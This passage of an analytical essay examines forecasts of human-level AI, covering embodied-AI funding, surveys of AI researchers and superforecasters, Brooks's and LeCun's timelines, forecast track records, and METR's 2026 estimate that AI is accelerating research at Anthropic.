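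In its annual work report in March 2025, the Chinese government named embodied AI among the industries of the future that it wanted to develop. By November, more than 150 companies were making humanoid robots, and the state planning agency was warning of a possible bubble. *From Words to Worlds* (Shimel, 2026), a trade report on world models, treats data about the physical world as a Chinese advantage. LeCun told MIT Technology Review that the makers of these robots plan the kung fu and dancing in advance, and that nobody knows how to make such robots smart enough to be useful. Whatever the quality of the results, embodied research in China is not starved of support.

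Europe has talent and public programmes, but much less money. The European Union planned to put about €1.3 billion, only part of it for robots, into a partnership on AI, data and robotics between 2021 and 2030. AMI raised most of that amount in one funding round. LeCun put AMI's headquarters in Paris because he thinks Europe has many good researchers who lack the right conditions, and because governments want an advanced AI company that is neither American nor Chinese.

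The comparison between regions weakens the idea that a single worldwide race is pulling everyone towards language models. That idea fits Silicon Valley best, as LeCun's wording suggests.

### Whether private money replaces open research

FAIR released papers, code and trained models, and much of the later work on world models, such as JEPA-VLA and DINO-WM, depended on them. Meta's *Reimagining Independence* (July 2026) describes how the University of Pittsburgh was using Meta's models in robots that assist people with disabilities. A start-up can continue FAIR's research with more money and still leave other researchers worse off if it does not share its results.

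TechCrunch reported in September 2026 that world-model companies such as AMI were keeping a lot of secrets, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). Transformer mentions at least one start-up that is seeking an alternative to language models and has told nobody what it is doing. Companies without products have a reason to be secretive, since their ideas are most of what they own.

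But LeCun still publishes, and he has kept his professorship at New York University, where he has doctoral students. In 2026 he co-wrote the LeJEPA proof, the Push-T tests and the October study with Balestriero. The first two used simple simulated worlds and could have come from a university. The test of AMI's openness will be whether it releases its first large model, or at least explains how it was trained, as Meta did with V-JEPA 2.

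LeCun says the most exciting work on world models is coming from universities rather than big industrial laboratories. He advises academics to leave language models to companies, although he agrees they need more access to compute. If he is right, the scaling race has not stopped the research he cares about and may even have pushed some academics towards it.

These cases support a narrower claim than the one the doubters usually make. At Meta, embodied and self-supervised research lost staff, priority and probably compute while the company expanded its work on language models. By 2026, private money for the same kinds of research was not generally scarce, at least for well-known founders. The most plausible lasting loss is of laboratories like FAIR, which had access to a large company's computers and gave away the work they produced.

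## Forecasts of ten years or longer and how they have fared

Human-level AI could be close even if present methods are not enough, because somebody could find the missing idea next year. To conclude that it is at least ten years away, the doubters must also assume that the missing ideas will take a long time to find and develop, and that AI won't speed up the search by much. The AAAI survey supports neither assumption, since its question about scaling didn't ask for a date.

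### How long a new idea takes

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. His main example is the neural network. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a computational model of a neuron in 1943, and the version that today's networks use became established in 1960. Neural networks didn't overtake other methods of labelling images until 2012, and today's language models took another decade.

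The length of the wait depends on what kind of idea is missing. Brooks also says that a solid demonstration is often followed by a gold rush, with major variations on the same idea appearing every six months or so. The transformer arguably belongs to such a period. Its inventors described it in June 2017, OpenAI announced GPT-3 three years later, and Brooks dates the general acceptance of language models to 2023. Another idea of that size might take three to six years, but one as new as the artificial neuron was in 1943 could take decades. If the missing idea is JEPA, which LeCun proposed in 2022, a solid demonstration would come between 2032 and 2042 by Brooks's rule.

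Brooks chose his examples and gives no list of ideas with start and end dates, so it is hard to tell how typical ten to twenty years is. When a reader suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, he replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which people had also made about his earlier examples. His warning is fair, but it isn't evidence about how fast research moves now.

Brooks treats deployment separately, and thinks software typically takes 20 years or more to spread and hardware takes longer, while the technologies that reshaped the world economy needed over 50 years of large-scale use. Brooks heard a talk about a self-driving car on a motorway near Munich in 1987, and Waymo still runs only a tiny share of San Francisco's cars. However, slow adoption can't vindicate a forecast about what AI will be able to do, because a machine can reach human level long before most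 businesses buy one.

### LeCun's dates

LeCun also expects a long search, but his estimates have varied. In 2024 he thought human-level AI might be at least a decade away, according to Digital Watch's *Human-level AI still a decade away, Meta scientist warns*. IBTimes UK's *AI Will Take "Decades" to Reach Human-Level Intelligence, Says Godfather of AI* reports that he told a symposium in Hong Kong it could take "decades". In April 2026 he told an audience at Brown University that, at the very best, people might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level AI.

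These remarks are compatible because each sets only an earliest date. The first implies 2034 or later, and the last implies 2031 or later. The lack of a latest date also makes them hard to score. At Brown, LeCun explained his caution by saying that AI has been harder than researchers thought throughout the past 70 years.

LeCun's forecast about AI agents is easier to check. ETCentric's *CES* (2025) reports that a January 2025 conversation with him concluded that agents would take 10 to 15 years to become ubiquitous. Less than two years later, OpenAI ran about 10,000 of them on a single mathematical problem. "Ubiquitous" is vague, and few people have an agent that can do housework, but 10 to 15 years already looks too long for agents that work on a computer.

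### What the surveys asked

In autumn 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the largest survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading venues in the previous year. The team asked 1,714 of them when unaided machines could do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047.

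The 2022 survey, taken before ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, had put the 50% date at 2060, a change of only one year from six years earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that when researchers contacted some of the 2016 respondents again in 2019, that group's combined date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes an older poll that put the 50% date at around 2040 to 2050.

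The wording of the question affects the forecasts more than any of these changes. Grace and colleagues asked another 774 people when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. They gave a 50% chance of this by 2116, 69 years later than the equivalent date for every task. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The team doesn't know why they differ. Respondents may think more about physical work when asked about occupations, or they may forecast when employers will adopt the machines, although they were instructed not to.

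Asking for a probability instead of a date also makes a large difference. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reexamines the raw answers about tasks. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a given probability, and their median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years. The others estimated the probability for a given number of years, and their median answer was 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years.

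Combining the answers requires further choices. The mean answer for a 50% chance of automating every occupation was 784,000 years, because a few people entered enormous numbers. Adamczewski prefers the median and merges the questions about tasks and occupations, which gives 2073. He would rather people quoted a range, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the eighth wave of a newer panel survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Its definition of AGI excludes physical work. The system must be commercially available and able to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The institute asked whether most panellists would agree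 before 2100 that such a system existed, and if so, when.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen this century. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 2047 on the same assumption. News reports could easily leave that assumption out. When the 20% chance that it does not happen this century is included, the experts' answers imply a chance of about 20% by 2039 and do not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

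Forecast dates can also depend on who is surveyed. Epoch AI reports on an AI Digest forecasting survey of 421 people, recruited mainly through X and AI Digest's newsletter. The survey's definition of human-level AI matched the one in AI Impacts' question about tasks, but half of the respondents expected it by 2030.

| Who answered | What has to happen | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task | 2047 |
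| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 2116 |
| AI researchers, 2023, both questions merged | Either of the above | 2073 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Digest's forecasters | Machines can do every task | 2030 |

According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the central estimates from prediction markets and compute-based models fall in the 2030s. Most of the surveyed researchers agree with the doubters that human-level AI is more likely than not to take more than ten years. That is a much weaker claim than saying it will take at least ten years. In Adamczewski's table, the 2023 forecast that gave a 50% chance by 2047 also gave a 20% chance by 2031.

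### Forecasts that were too slow

Nobody can check a forecast for 2047 yet, but many of the same people also forecast events that have since happened. In 2023, the researchers expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI Impacts asked again in December 2024, in a survey of more than 1,000 researchers published in 2026. The median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

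OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, 21 months after the researchers had given a median forecast of 2054. That median still allowed some chance of an early solution, so one surprise doesn't prove that the forecasters were careless. But people who followed AI closely were also far off. Benjamin Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

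Shorter forecasts have a more mixed record. FrontierMath is a set of extremely difficult math problems whose answers a computer can check. METR measures the longest software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, where a task's length is the time it would take a human expert.

| Measure | Who forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest's forecasters | 40% | 40.7% |
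| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd, in 2025 | 32% | 94% by September |
| Fixing real software faults, end of 2025 | AI Digest's forecasters | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests, end of 2025 | AI Digest's forecasters | 62% | 82% |
| Length of software task, end of 2026 | Expert panel, in spring 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest's forecasters | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

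The expert panel's forecast for task length had nearly come true before the survey closed. OpenAI and Anthropic alone reached combined annualized revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, while superforecasters had expected $90 billion by December. These revenue figures also count against Brooks's view that software takes decades to spread. However, Todd notes that, as most forecasters expected, AI has not yet had a large effect on employment or economic output.

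Doing well on short-term forecasts doesn't show whose long-term forecast is right. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. Two people can predict the same test scores and still disagree about how much the tests show. Erdil, who thinks human-level AI is decades away, and Eli Lifland, who expects it much sooner, disagree in this way.

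### Forecasts that were too fast

Optimists have also made many mistakes. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, had settled five, rating one a success and four failures. The four failed predictions were that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that, by the end of 2025, AI would write 90% of code, be smarter than any human and join the workforce as agents. The site collects the most prominent predictions, so its list isn't a representative sample. Todd thinks AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

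The errors have been larger for robots and cars. On 1 January 2018, when many people expected driverless cars within a few years, Brooks published a list of developments and the dates before which they would not happen, and he has scored it every year since. He predicted that no driverless taxi service would cover ten major American cities before 2025. Waymo operated in five in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. He also predicted that no such service would reach 50 cities before 2028, and he now counts that forecast as correct because he doesn't think Waymo will grow fivefold in 2027.

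Brooks did not expect to see a laboratory robot carry a parcel from a van into a house before 2025, or one that could get around almost any American home before 2026. By mid-2026 he had seen no convincing demonstration of either. He also gave 2028 as the earliest date for a robot that could help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. He now thinks that will take much longer, and that his forecasts were slightly too optimistic overall.

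A "no earlier than" forecast is easy to get right, though. Someone who said nothing on the list would happen before 2100 would have a perfect score so far. Brooks also sometimes scores himself generously. In 2018 he predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as that thing. But language models are deep learning, so their arrival is better evidence of how much further deep learning could go. His record is strongest on physical machines, where he gave definite dates and most of the industry was promising earlier ones.

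### The forecast for 2027

The second premise, that AI won't speed up the search much, became harder to defend in November 2026. A small METR team had spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the team's finding that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

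The estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the team includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

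If the estimate is right, AI is making Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Models improve through both more training compute and better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then:

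rate of improvement in methods = constant × √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same computing power, two to three times the progress takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises the labour estimate to about ten times because researchers use up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate a factor of about 12.

Other measurements are much lower, though they cover different people and earlier tools. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, participants thought that AI tools had raised the value of their work by a median factor of 1.4 to 2. A controlled experiment would be better evidence than self-reports, but METR (2026) reported in February that its latest attempt had given unreliable results. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured gain too small.

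The AI Futures Project, which wrote the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecast within days of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather have AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

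The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately and substantially slows development. Lifland and colleagues are calling for a pause, and if governments or companies adopt one, the date could slip without showing that the forecast was wrong.

METR's estimate influenced the new dates more than any other single factor. Lifland and colleagues take it to mean that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high, and they have not settled on an explanation for the model's error. Their simpler methods, which extend recent trends, give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, but several of these methods also depend on Anthropic's figures or its employees' estimates.

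The August forecasts were much less certain. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each predicted when AI would be able to replace a leading company's software engineers, which is an easier goal than replacing its researchers. Their median dates ran from November 2027 to January 2030. But Halstead gave a 10% chance that it would take until after January 2050, and Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would take until after October 2070. They estimated that events had moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, their best-known scenario.

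### What faster research would change

Suppose a missing idea would take 15 years at the old pace, the middle of Brooks's range. The effect of AI depends on how much of the work it can speed up:

years needed = 15 × (fixed share + (1 − fixed share) ÷ speed-up)

| Share of the work that AI can't speed up | No speed-up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 years | 7.5 years | 1.5 years |
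| Half | 15 years | 11.3 years | 8.3 years |
| Four-fifths | 15 years | 13.5 years | 12.3 years |

The fixed share may be small in language-model research, because most experiments run on computers. It is probably larger in robotics, where somebody has to build the hands and sensors, and testing whether a robot can look after a kitchen for a month takes a month. Simulation and large fleets of robots would reduce that share. Still, Lifland and colleagues could be right about AI researchers in 2027 while household robots remain ten years away.

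### From mathematics to physical skill

The researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to install the electrical wiring in a new home in 17 years and to solve a Millennium-type problem in 27. But AI solved the mathematical problem first, and even Xiaomi's robots still often fail at new tasks much simpler than wiring a house. The researchers seem to have judged difficulty by what people find hard, the mistake Moravec warned about. This is a reason to trust their dates for physical work less, but it doesn't show whether those dates are too early or too late.

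How to correct these forecasts depends on why AI improved so quickly at mathematics. If forecasters generally underestimated what more compute and better training can do, their dates for robots are probably too late as well. Generalist's rapid gains at tasks such as folding boxes fit that explanation. If Marcus is right that mathematics was a special case because computers can check proofs, the same error applies to programming and other work that software can test, but much less to plumbing or nursing.

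The expert panel's date of 2050 needs the most revision under either explanation. It covers only non-physical work, and the panellists gave it in spring 2026, before the autumn's proofs and METR's assessment. The 2047 date for every task is harder to correct because it also depends on physical skills, where Brooks's cautious forecasts have held up well.

Brooks scored two of his robot forecasts for 2028 early, partly because he had seen no real progress in over eight years. Mathematics offers a warning about that argument, since the best published score on FrontierMath rose from 2% in late 2024 to 94% by September 2026. A robot for elderly people also needs hardware, testing and customers, so the 2028 forecasts will probably hold. His newer forecast, that robots' usable dexterity will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, leaves ten years in which a similar jump could happen.
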